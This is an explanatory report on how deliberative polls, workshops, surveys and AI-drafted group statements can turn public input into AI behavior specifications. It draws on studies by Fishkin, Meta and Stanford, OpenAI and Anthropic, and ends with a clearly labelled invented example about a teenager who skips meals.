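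But the reply does not cover everything TechEthos published. The later report describes its three values as "prioritised" by citizens and recommends, based on more than 300 participants, that future research advance them. A claim about priorities is a claim about how much people care, so it needs to be supported by measurement. De Ninno and colleagues are in a similar position. They write that they did not set out to show they could predict behavior, but they use the accuracy of their predictions to argue that their profiles are adequate.

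A developer can avoid this confusion by using workshops to write the questions and surveys to count the answers. For the girl's case, it could run several small workshops with different stories and include teenagers who have had eating disorders, with clinical support. The organizers would record people's exact words and the card or story that prompted them. They would look for conditions that change the right reply, such as fear of a parent, a previous illness or a doctor who already knows. Each condition could become an option in a larger survey or a worked case for the developer to test.

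One participant's comment can justify adding a test case. If someone points out that an alert could reach the parent who is hurting the girl, the developer should check what its model does in that situation. Turning the comment into a rule for everyone would require evidence that the problem is real and that other people accept the solution.

Some of the views participants express in workshops won't fit into a specification. For example, a participant may insist that no company should be a teenager's confidant, whatever its assistant says to her. Replacing this objection with the closest rule would misrepresent it. The specification's writers should record it as a refusal and pass it on to those who decide whether to offer the product to teenagers.

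## Deliberation studies: framing, opinion change and quality of reasoning

The board game was only a small part of each TechEthos workshop. If the workshops changed anyone's mind, the discussion may have done it, and discussion doesn't require a game. Political scientists have run organized discussions for decades, often with control groups, so a developer can check what discussion achieves before paying for a game.

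### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys people's opinions before and after a long discussion. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019.

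NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of voters from its national panel and surveyed them before they saw any material. The participants then received a briefing with arguments for and against each policy option. A committee whose members held different views had checked it for balance and accuracy. In Dallas, participants talked in randomly assigned, moderated groups of about 13. Between discussions, they questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Just before leaving, they answered the first survey again. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys but did not attend.

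A deliberative poll about the girl who skips meals would first ask a random sample whether the assistant should alert her parents. The briefing would explain how little an alert discloses. The groups might then ask a clinician how quickly skipped meals become dangerous, and a social worker what happens when the parent who gets the alert is violent. The second survey would show how many people had changed their answers, and the control group would show how many would have done so anyway. That number could be large, since people often change their answers to divisive moral questions without discussing them.

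### Framing depends on who is in the group

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read one of two articles about a proposed campaign finance reform. One article presented the reform as a matter of free speech and the other as a matter of special interests, and readers' opinions depended on which article they saw. This framing effect persisted when people discussed the reform only with others who had read the same article, but it disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both. The effect had also faded when the researchers asked again ten days later.

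Druckman concluded from later experiments that competing frames and mixed discussion groups can overcome framing effects, as cited in *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites a study by Sean Westwood in which participants persuaded each other more effectively than anyone else persuaded them.

A workshop organizer who uses two opposite stories about the girl should therefore mix the two audiences at each table, so that people can hear what their own story left out. But mixing helps only if someone at the table brings the missing consideration, and if both stories share a premise, the whole table will probably accept it.

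### Whether the new opinions last

The voters in Dallas rated 47 proposals on immigration, health care and other topics from 0 to 10. Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 of these, and moved closer together on 20 of the 26 over the weekend. Republican support for the toughest immigration measures and Democratic support for the most ambitious plans to redistribute money each changed by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group's answers barely changed.

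Ten months later, in July 2020, Fishkin's team surveyed both groups again. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 divisive proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. Participants had moved much of the way back toward their original positions, and once the researchers accounted for the control group's changes, the effect of the weekend seemed to have disappeared. Participants' feelings toward the other party had also mostly returned to what they were before, according to PolicyEd.

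Changes in political engagement lasted longer. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to. A year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers found no sign that differences in who dropped out of each group had caused this gap. They suggest that the weekend made participants more engaged citizens, who then connected their policy views to their vote.

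Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to old opinions doesn't undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when they have just heard the arguments, and memories naturally fade afterwards. This is reasonable if a developer wants advice. A jury's verdict still counts after the jurors have forgotten the evidence. But the developer could not claim that participants would still support its rule ten months later, and the users who live under the rule would not have attended the discussion.

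The July survey also can't show whether participants forgot the arguments or reconsidered them. A pandemic and a bitter election campaign had begun in the meantime, and some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds again. A developer could find out by giving a random half of the participants a short reminder of the arguments before the follow-up survey. If the reminder brought back their earlier answers, they had probably forgotten the arguments, and if it did not, the developer should take their latest answers more seriously.

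Nobody asked the policy questions between the end of the weekend and July, so it isn't clear how quickly the opinions faded. Several revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec came two or three months apart, and opinions might last that long. If a game still affected players' opinions after ten months, compared with a control group, its effect would have lasted longer than that of four days of discussion with experts.

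### Two ways to score a discussion

Even a short-lived opinion may be worth having if people reasoned well to reach it. Deliberation quality is how well participants in a discussion give reasons, listen to opposing views and connect their values to their choices. The two best-known measures of deliberation quality cover different parts of this definition.

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index in 2003. Coders read a transcript and rate each contribution for features such as whether the speaker gives reasons and shows respect for other people's positions. A father who says "Just tell her parents" would score low on reasons. He would score higher on both reasons and respect if he said, "Tell her parents, because she could collapse before anyone notices, though I understand the worry about violent fathers."

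The index does not check whether the father's claim is true or whether his final choice fits his reasons. It also has no established standard for a high or low score, as Bächtiger and Lindell note in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, so they compare discussions with an example of good practice.

The Deliberative Reason Index uses surveys instead of transcripts. Participants sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how much they agree with them, and then rank a handful of possible actions. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their views are on the statements and how similar their rankings of the actions are. Both figures are correlations, which run from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). If people's reasons are connected to their choices in a way the group shares, the two figures should be about equal. The researchers measure how far each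 pair falls short of this:

distance = |agreement on statements − agreement on actions| ÷ √2

The table gives invented figures for the girl's case.

| Pair | Agreement on statements | Agreement on actions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and teacher, before discussion | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.85 |
| Mother and teacher, after discussion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Mother and privacy campaigner | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

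The mother and the teacher have much the same concerns but want the assistant to do nearly opposite things, so at least one of them has probably misunderstood what an alert does. The mother and the campaigner disagree about almost everything, but they are consistent because their different choices reflect different values. The group's score combines all the pairs and is higher when the distances are small. The index therefore doesn't reward consensus, and a developer could use it to tell a misunderstanding from a real conflict of values.

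Niemeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a dispute over a rough road through Australia's Daintree rainforest. Members of a citizens' jury could recommend paving the road, closing it or several options in between. Before they met, they agreed on many of the considerations but ranked the options almost as if at random, and the jury scored −0.07. The researchers attribute this to misleading claims from both environmental and development groups. After the discussion, the jury scored 0.49.

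Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums analyzed. On average, taking part raised the score by about 0.11 on a scale that in practice runs mostly from 0 to 1. In a Swedish study, both discussion groups improved, while the control group, which only answered the survey twice, did not.

The largest gains came from forums that spent time building the group at the start, especially when members wrote their own rules for the discussion. This helped most on complicated topics. Without this preparation, the promise of a direct effect on policy may have made reasoning worse on such topics, perhaps because people started bargaining for their preferred outcome. A developer that promises to adopt a forum's recommendation on teenagers should therefore allow time for group building. Niemeyer and colleagues note that rules are especially influential when players make them, and a cooperative game might be a good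 way to get strangers to write their own.

A higher score doesn't show that participants got the facts right, because a group can be consistent about a shared mistake. Some of the rise could come from more careful answers, since careless rankings scatter pairs widely, just as careless answers made choices look more random in the medical studies. The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 participants in the 19 forums, so it may overrepresent those who took the discussion seriously.

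No team behind the games and workshops described so far reported a score on either index. The Discourse Quality Index requires recordings and trained coders, but the Deliberative Reason Index needs only a questionnaire before and after play. TechEthos could have used the second index with a suitable set of statements.

### Forums about AI

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals by video while software managed the speaking order. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares the participants with 1,108 people who had also expressed interest but whom the organizers did not invite. This is a good control group because people who want to spend a weekend discussing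 chatbots may differ from those who don't.

For each country, the table shows the proposal whose average rating changed most compared with the control group. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10.

| Country | Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in rating relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% | 30% | −1.15 |
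| Germany | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organizations | 42% | 51% | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can view and delete them | 75% | 88% | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 44% | 34% | −0.60 |

Most opinions changed much less. Across the four countries, the researchers made 144 comparisons with the control groups and found 30 statistically significant differences, compared with the seven or so that chance alone would produce. Stanford's researchers point out that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is also a considered judgment. That is true of participants who took the counterarguments seriously, but an unchanged percentage doesn't show how many did.

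Without a control group, the developer would have overestimated how much the discussion contributed to some of the largest changes in opinion. For example, American support for confining an entertainment chatbot to its assigned personality rose from 43% to 58%. Opposition fell by less than 3 points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by almost 11. The average rating rose by 0.58, but this was only 0.28 more than in the control group, and the difference was not significant.

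One question was how often a chatbot should remind users that it is not a person, which is close to something a behavior specification has to settle. Before the discussion, a third of Americans wanted a reminder in every reply. Afterwards only 19% did, and support rose for periodic reminders and for a single notice at registration. No option won a majority in any country. A developer could conclude that constant reminders are unpopular once people have thought about them, but would still have to choose the interval.

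The answers also show how consistent participants were. Participants judged whether users, informed or not, should be free to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds". They also judged whether informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". Romance with a chatbot is legal in all four countries, so nearly anyone who accepts the first proposal should accept the second. Yet the first was more popular in every country.

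| Country | Gap in support before discussion | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 28 points | 26 points |
| Germany | 24 points | 10 points |
| Spain | 20 points | 10 points |
| United States | 9 points | 5 points |

The smaller gaps suggest that discussion made people more consistent, but the control groups clearly support this only in Germany. In Spain, the average ratings of the two proposals converged at least as much among people who did not attend. In Brazil, a weekend of discussion hardly changed the gap. A developer that tested only the general wording in Brazil would have found 64% support for the freedom, but only 38% accepted it when the question mentioned romance.

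Meta and Stanford later asked 319 Americans about AI glasses that can record their surroundings. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for the glasses rose from 63% to 80%. Participants also considered the same proposals in a scenario set ten years from now, when many people wear such glasses. After the discussion, 86% wanted to control recording themselves today and 83% wanted the same in the future scenario.

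This is only weak evidence that imagined futures make little difference, because the same people answered both versions and could repeat their answers, and because a short description of the future is much less vivid than a workshop with objects and stories. After the forum, 45% of participants still could not say what it means for a language model to hallucinate, that is, to make things up. People may not need to know this to form a considered judgment about AI glasses, but they would need it to judge how far to trust an assistant's advice on eating disorders.

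A forum on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, brought together Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in November 2025. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Both findings are specific enough to test. For example, a reviewer could check whether an agent asked for approval before sending money.

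### Group statements written by an AI

Percentages still have to be turned into text, and an AI system can help. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and the system predicts how each member would rank them. It shows the group the statement it predicts they will rank highest overall, collects their criticism and writes a revised version.

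In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also moved closer together. The researchers found that successful statements included the minority's objections while respecting the majority's position. They obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

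A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, though a system that matches a human mediator could serve thousands of groups at once. The bigger problem for a behavior specification is that a group can easily endorse a vague statement such as "balance the girl's safety with her trust". Before the group votes, a developer could require the statement to be specific enough to determine how the AI should respond in a few test conversations.

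Group members never speak to each other directly, so these experiments can't show what conversation would add to a good summary and a round of criticism. A developer should be cautious about having a model draft the rules for models like itself. The developer could ask participants to compare the model's statement with one a person wrote, without telling them which is which.

### Group pressure, polarization and biased briefings

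People may go along with a confident speaker or the majority. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by collecting answers privately, so nobody has to defend a vote in front of the group. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that the Deliberative Reason Index, which usually rose, would have fallen if members had copied each other's choices without changing their reasons. They acknowledge that conformity on both reasons and choices would raise the index. However, pairs who continued to disagree about both also became more consistent, which conformity doesn't explain.

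This evidence is good but indirect. A dominant speaker could persuade people of both the reasons and the conclusion, and they might sincerely repeat them in private. Organizers assign people to small groups at random, so they could check whether members of the same group end up with more similar views than members of different groups. The 523 voters in Dallas formed about 40 groups, which would be enough to detect a strong effect. If one group of parents turned sharply against alerts and the others did not, the developer should look at what happened in that group before using its answers.

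Discussion among like-minded people can also make them more extreme, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization. The Dallas groups mixed people of different parties, and the parties moved closer together on most of the divisive proposals. Participants moved to the left on four topics and to the right on the economy, so they did not simply drift to the center. In the 2023 chatbot forum, differences between people who had and had not used chatbots also generally narrowed.

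These results come from deliberately mixed groups with moderators and balanced briefings, so they are weak evidence that a workshop of technology enthusiasts would go well. Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) mention studies suggesting that discussions close to the deliberative ideal are rare, although groups sometimes do surprisingly well. For the girl's case, organizers would need to mix parents with teenagers and people who trust AI companies with people who don't, while a mix of political parties might matter much less.

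Biased briefings are harder to rule out, particularly when a company helps run a forum about its own products. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national samples from forums between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after the forum, by 1 to 12 points. Participants may have learned about useful applications, or the materials may have been too favorable to AI. One in five participants in the AI glasses forum agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

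Yet participants did not always adopt positions that suit the companies. In 2023, they turned against the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge, and in 2025 support for no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Outside experts had vetted the briefings. Niemeyer and colleagues also found no sign that experts' framing caused the improvements in their forums.

Bias can also come from the list of proposals. Participants in the AI glasses forum could choose who should set the rules in public places, but none of the proposals was to ban the glasses there. Balanced arguments about each proposal don't make up for a missing proposal. For the girl's case, critics of the company should be able to add proposals, including one that teenagers should not have access to the assistant. Organizers could also have supporters and opponents of alerts write separate briefings, randomly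 assign each participant to read one, and see whether discussion in mixed groups removes the difference in opinion between the two sets of readers.

### Separating play from talk

America in One Room and the chatbot forum compared people who got a briefing, experts and discussion with people who got none of these, so they can't show how much discussion added to the reading. Workshops that add games don't separate the effect of play from the effects of the other activities. To measure what play contributes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups and give everyone two sessions of equal length.

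| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Read about the girl's case alone | Write down reasons alone |
| Discussion alone | Read about the girl's case alone | Discuss it in a moderated group |
| Game alone | Play through the case alone | Write down reasons alone |
| Both | Play through the case alone | Discuss it in a moderated group |

All four groups would get the same facts, and the same experts would answer their questions in writing. The game would be single-player, because a board game would introduce discussion into the group meant to play without it. As in the trial proposed earlier to compare a game with a questionnaire, the scoring would favor the girl's safety for half the players and her trust for the rest. In the group that both plays and discusses, some tables would mix players from the two versions and others would keep them apart. If Druckman and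 Nelson's result carries over from articles to games, the scoring's influence should disappear only at the mixed tables.

The follow-up surveys would also match that trial's, but everyone would answer the questions before the first session as well. The researchers could then calculate the change in the Deliberative Reason Index for all four groups. They could use the Discourse Quality Index only for the groups that held discussions.

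Suppose that after three weeks, the share of answers matching those people gave after the second session is 75% with neither activity, 80% with discussion alone, 78% with the game alone and 86% with both. The game then adds 3 points without discussion (78 − 75) and 6 points with it (86 − 80), which would suggest that play gives people something useful to talk about. If the group that did both also reached only 80%, the game would add nothing to a discussion, and the developer could spend the money on more discussion groups.

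Because half of all participants play, each group can be smaller than in a simple comparison of a game with a questionnaire. The earlier estimate of 470 people on each side becomes 235 in each of the four groups, if the game helps equally with and without discussion. But people who talk to each other become more alike, so each of them provides less independent information. If 5% of the variation in answers lies between tables of ten, the discussion groups need 45% more people:

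1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

That makes about 340 people in each of the two discussion groups and 1,150 in total, before allowing for drop-out. Testing whether the game works better with discussion than without it would require about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. Asking about several divisive cases would reduce these numbers. The chatbot forum and its control groups included more than 2,600 people, so the companies that already pay for such forums could run a study on this scale.

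## How public input becomes specification text

Even a large trial of the girl's case would produce only percentages, transcripts and lists of reasons. Someone would still have to turn these into sentences that a model can follow and a tester can check. OpenAI has tried this with survey answers and published an unusually detailed account.

### OpenAI's study of its own rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, each saw 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies, explained the ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good reply and could add their own.

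HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 1,012 participants, 1,078 prompts with their replies, and 18,384 evaluations in the released data. About 17 people therefore judged each prompt. If they split evenly between two replies, the margin of error would be 24 percentage points. The study could find patterns across many prompts, but it could not settle a single case like the girl's.

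OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

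The 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret. Four replies make six pairs, and if one reply is plainly bad, three of those pairs are easy. People could agree with the model 100% of the time on the easy pairs and only 60% of the time on the other three, and the average would still be 80%. On the other hand, people in the kidney studies departed from their own usual answer up to 15% of the time on divisive questions, so even a perfect ranker could not have matched them much more than 85% of the time on such questions.

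The agreement may also come partly from the model's earlier training rather than the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. That training could let the model match people's rankings without using the document. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the replies with no rules, and again with a few of the rules reversed. If the agreement hardly changed, the 80% figure would be little evidence about the text.

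### From disagreements to drafts

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new text. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed changes based on the rankings and explanations, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

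The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed, inferring in one conversation that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. A drafter working on the girl's case would need the same skill, because a teenager who mentions skipped meals in passing may be testing whether anyone reacts. The automated version can process a million people's explanations, which one researcher can't, but it is partly circular because the same ranker identified the disagreements and scored whether drafts had fixed them. A draft could score well because it suits how the ranker applies the rules, and OpenAI warns that a different model might produce different results.

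The proposals then went through internal review. OpenAI separated clarifications, where participants wanted something the Model Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and turned some down. The three best-documented outcomes are these:

| What many participants favored | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience, whatever the politician or party | Adopted as a clarification | The old wording was ambiguous |
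| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Matched OpenAI's earlier intentions, but safeguards needed more work |

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes the adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" regardless of its subject. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version is easier to apply because "general" could describe either the topic or the audience. A reviewer can now approve a speech praising one candidate as long as it doesn't single out particular voters.

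None of these three outcomes overturned a position OpenAI already held. Public input helped most where people wanted what the company had meant to say. It was useful for editing the rules, but fell far short of deciding what they should be.

OpenAI acknowledges the study's limits. It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the new sentences match what participants meant. Participants judged each reply in isolation, and could favor erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. The study also did not capture how preferences change over time. OpenAI concludes that it needs methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate. Advocates of games and workshops say these formats can provide both.

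### What the participants' criteria added

A ranking doesn't show the reasons behind it, so OpenAI's researchers returned to the criteria that participants had scored or written. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used language models to help clean the data and kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They published the full set, including criteria that contradicted each other, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

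A summary can easily lose a difficult question, as the shorter version shows. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full set, participants gave positive scores both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The shorter version omits both. Its instructions are to warn of legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. These are sensible, but a writer who saw only them would not know that participants had raised the question of whether to reproach the user.

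The scoring method adds a distortion of its own. Up to 20 or so people scored each ready-made criterion, but only its author scored a criterion that a participant had written. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied the average score by the fourth root of the number of people who gave one. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people scored at 5 on average counts for 10 points:

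5 × 16^(1/4) = 10

A criterion that one person wrote and scored at 10 also counts for 10 points. This protects unusual ideas, which is a reasonable aim, but it lets a single enthusiast match 16 moderately favorable people. The right weighting depends on whether the developer is looking for ideas or measuring support.

The researchers tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, and it placed higher in the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Averaging removes much of the disagreement among individuals, so a rule that satisfies the group as a whole may still disappoint many of its members.

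This follow-up nearly measured stability. The returning participants saw only prompts they had judged before, but each prompt came with just one of its four original replies and two rewritten versions of that reply. No pair of replies was repeated, so the researchers could not compare a person's earlier choice with a later one. Repeating one original pair for each prompt would have added a few seconds to the task and shown how often people ranked the same replies the same way.

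### Votes on principles and judgments of wisdom

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, came closer to using the public's own sentences. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), they asked roughly 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for an AI model and to propose new ones. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements supported in every group.

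The team removed duplicates, merged similar statements and turned the most widely supported ones into training principles. A statement beginning "The AI should" became an instruction to "choose the response that" best fits the idea. About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic was using. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

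Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The two did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and it tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing. So developers can train a working model on principles from the public without making it worse.

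But the selection rule favored statements with broad support. For example, voters disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the rule excluded statements on both sides. A constitution built from points of agreement leaves the developer to resolve these conflicts. Participants also could not discuss the statements with each other, and they voted on statements that participants had written, not on the reworded principles.

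Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to deal with conflicts more directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which OpenAI funded. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot first interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to when advising her, and writes the answer on a "values card". Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one card's way of thinking to another's, and say whether that person has become wiser. If they say yes, an arrow is added from the first value to the second for that situation, and the values with the most arrows pointing to them rank highest.

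The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked at the top, although these people had no extra votes.

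Asking people what is wiser comes closer to eliciting a considered judgment than asking what they prefer, and a card records the reason along with the value. In the girl's case, a card might say to pay attention to whether she knows who could find out before she decides what to tell. Anthropic could probably use that sentence almost unchanged, because its constitution relies more on judgment than on rules, but OpenAI would still have to write the rule.

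Earlier experiments on framing point to a weakness in the method. A language model writes the stories in which people become wiser, and a well-told story could make almost any change look like growth. Researchers could test this by reversing the direction of each story for half of the participants. If many people judged both directions to be wiser, the arrows would reflect the storytelling. Participants rated fairness at the end of the exercise, so their ratings also don't show whether they would draw the same arrows a month later. The study produced a graph, but nobody trained a model on it.

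### What current specifications promise

A principle in the October 2025 Model Spec commits OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and "how AI behaviors are shaped". Mowshowitz found this group of principles unchanged in the October 2026 version. The commitment is broad and doesn't specify how many people OpenAI must ask, how often, or what happens when they disagree with the company.

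In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of several ways to hear from the public, alongside feedback forms and published criticism. It credited public feedback with many changes since 2024. Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 revision explains more clearly how authority is divided. OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. The company promises to keep learning from research, real-world use and feedback. An ordinary person can therefore change what the model does in her own conversation, but can only advise on its default behavior for everyone else.

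The revision also left less text for public input to influence. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance and now wants the model to adapt to each person's preferences. A workshop's conclusions about how warm or brief an assistant should be would have had an obvious place in earlier versions, but they would now be more useful as a product's default settings. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated loving humanity and being curious as matters of style when it dropped the sections on them. If he is right, the company could also consult the public on where to draw the line between style and values.

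When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it adopted one principle from the public constitution produced in its 2023 experiment, about respect for people with disabilities. In January 2026, a new constitution replaced the older list of principles. Anthropic's description of how it wrote the new one mentions comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public survey. The new constitution asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different worldviews would have reason to welcome. This gives the public's views some weight, but Claude has to estimate what those views are.

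Developers who want to do more have little help available. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs at all.

### An invented example, from workshop to clause

The people, quotations and figures in this example are invented. It follows one remark, about the girl who skips meals, through each step a developer would need.

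Forty-eight people, including teenagers and parents, play through the case at eight tables. At one table, a sixteen-year-old plays the girl. After she describes a week of skipped meals, the assistant tells her it can't promise to keep this secret, and she refuses to talk to it for the rest of the game. Afterwards she says, "I don't mind that there's a limit. I mind that you let me finish first." The facilitator writes down "wants more transparency", which leaves out her objection to the timing, the most useful part of the remark and one that a recording would have preserved.

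Two analysts now try to name the value behind the remark. One chooses honesty and the other privacy. Under an honesty rule the assistant would give a warning, but under a privacy rule it might keep the secret. Such differences are normal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted 1,500 people's written wishes for AI into categories of values. When two people labeled the same sample independently, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the analysts in the example go back to the sixteen-year-old, who settles on her own sentence: "She should know who might find out before she decides what to say."

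A member of the developer's staff turns this into a draft:

> If a user under 18 asks for secrecy about a possible danger to their health, the assistant should explain the limits of confidentiality before inviting further detail. It should then offer to help the user choose a trusted adult, who need not be a parent.

Nobody at the table mentioned an age limit or said what counts as a danger to health. The drafter had to add both, and someone should mark them as additions so that nobody later mistakes them for the public's view. The explanation also has to be true. If the product can notify parents in some situations, a model that misstates the limits would break a more basic rule about honesty.

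Testers then write 20 conversations with two replies each, and two reviewers mark all 40 replies as following or violating the draft. They disagree about seven. Five of these are in conversations where the girl reveals everything in her first message, so the assistant has no chance to warn her beforehand. Another is about a boy who doesn't want his mother to know that he skipped breakfast once. Under the draft, the assistant gives him a solemn speech about confidentiality. The drafter changes "before inviting further detail" to "at the first opportunity, and before inviting further detail", and "possible danger" to "serious danger". The second change is an improvement, but it introduces a threshold that the workshop participants never discussed.

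The developer sends the revised clause and four sample replies to all 48 participants, a step that OpenAI's study left out. Of the 42 who answer, 34 say the clause reflects the discussion. Five point out that the second sentence doesn't help a girl who has no adult she trusts, which became obvious only when they saw a sample reply asking her to name one. The drafter adds a doctor or a helpline as an alternative. The other three want the assistant to press for parents to be told in every case. Vaguer wording might win them over but would hide a real disagreement, so the developer records their objection and leaves the clause as it is.

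Forty-eight people are too few to measure support, so the developer surveys 1,200 others. Half read that the assistant "cannot promise secrecy" and half that it "may have to break her confidence". In the first group, 78% accept the rule, compared with 74% in the second. The margin of error on this 4-point difference is about 5 points, so there is no clear sign of a framing effect.

Three months later, the developer repeats the question. Overall support is again 76%, and 81% of people give the same answer as before. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to give an answer that differs from their settled view, this level of agreement implies that about 11% of answers do. Correcting for those answers puts estimated support at about 83%. The same survey asked how many days of skipped meals make a danger serious. Answers ranged from two days to six weeks and depended heavily on the example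 people had just read, so the developer does not put a number in the clause.

The developer adopts the warning as a rule for users under 18 and asks clinicians to define a serious danger. It rejects the proposal to push for involving parents in every case, because some teenagers are afraid of their parents, and postpones the helpline in countries where it has not yet found a reliable one. It publishes all four decisions with the reasons and the survey results, so readers can see which parts came from the public and which from the company.

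Adding a sentence to a specification doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In OpenAI's own tests in early 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time. The participants asked for a warning, and a developer that published the sentence without testing the model would not know how many teenagers get one.

### Which kinds of text suit public input

Some parts of a specification can make better use of such evidence than others.

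| Kind of text | What the public can supply | What the developer needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Worked cases | Realistic messages and reasons for preferring one reply | A principle that covers similar cases |
| Exceptions | Circumstances that change the right reply | How common and how dangerous they are |
| Defaults | The reply that most people would accept unasked | A way to serve those who would not |
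| Firm limits | Whether people accept a limit and its justification | Technical, legal and clinical knowledge of the danger |

Workshops and games are best suited to worked cases and exceptions, and surveys to defaults. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. The Model Spec is built around the same distinction, but a person who ranks four replies can't express it, so it helps to ask about it separately when setting defaults. For example, a parent might want the assistant to suggest a doctor to every teenager by default, but let a teenager who already has one turn the suggestion off.

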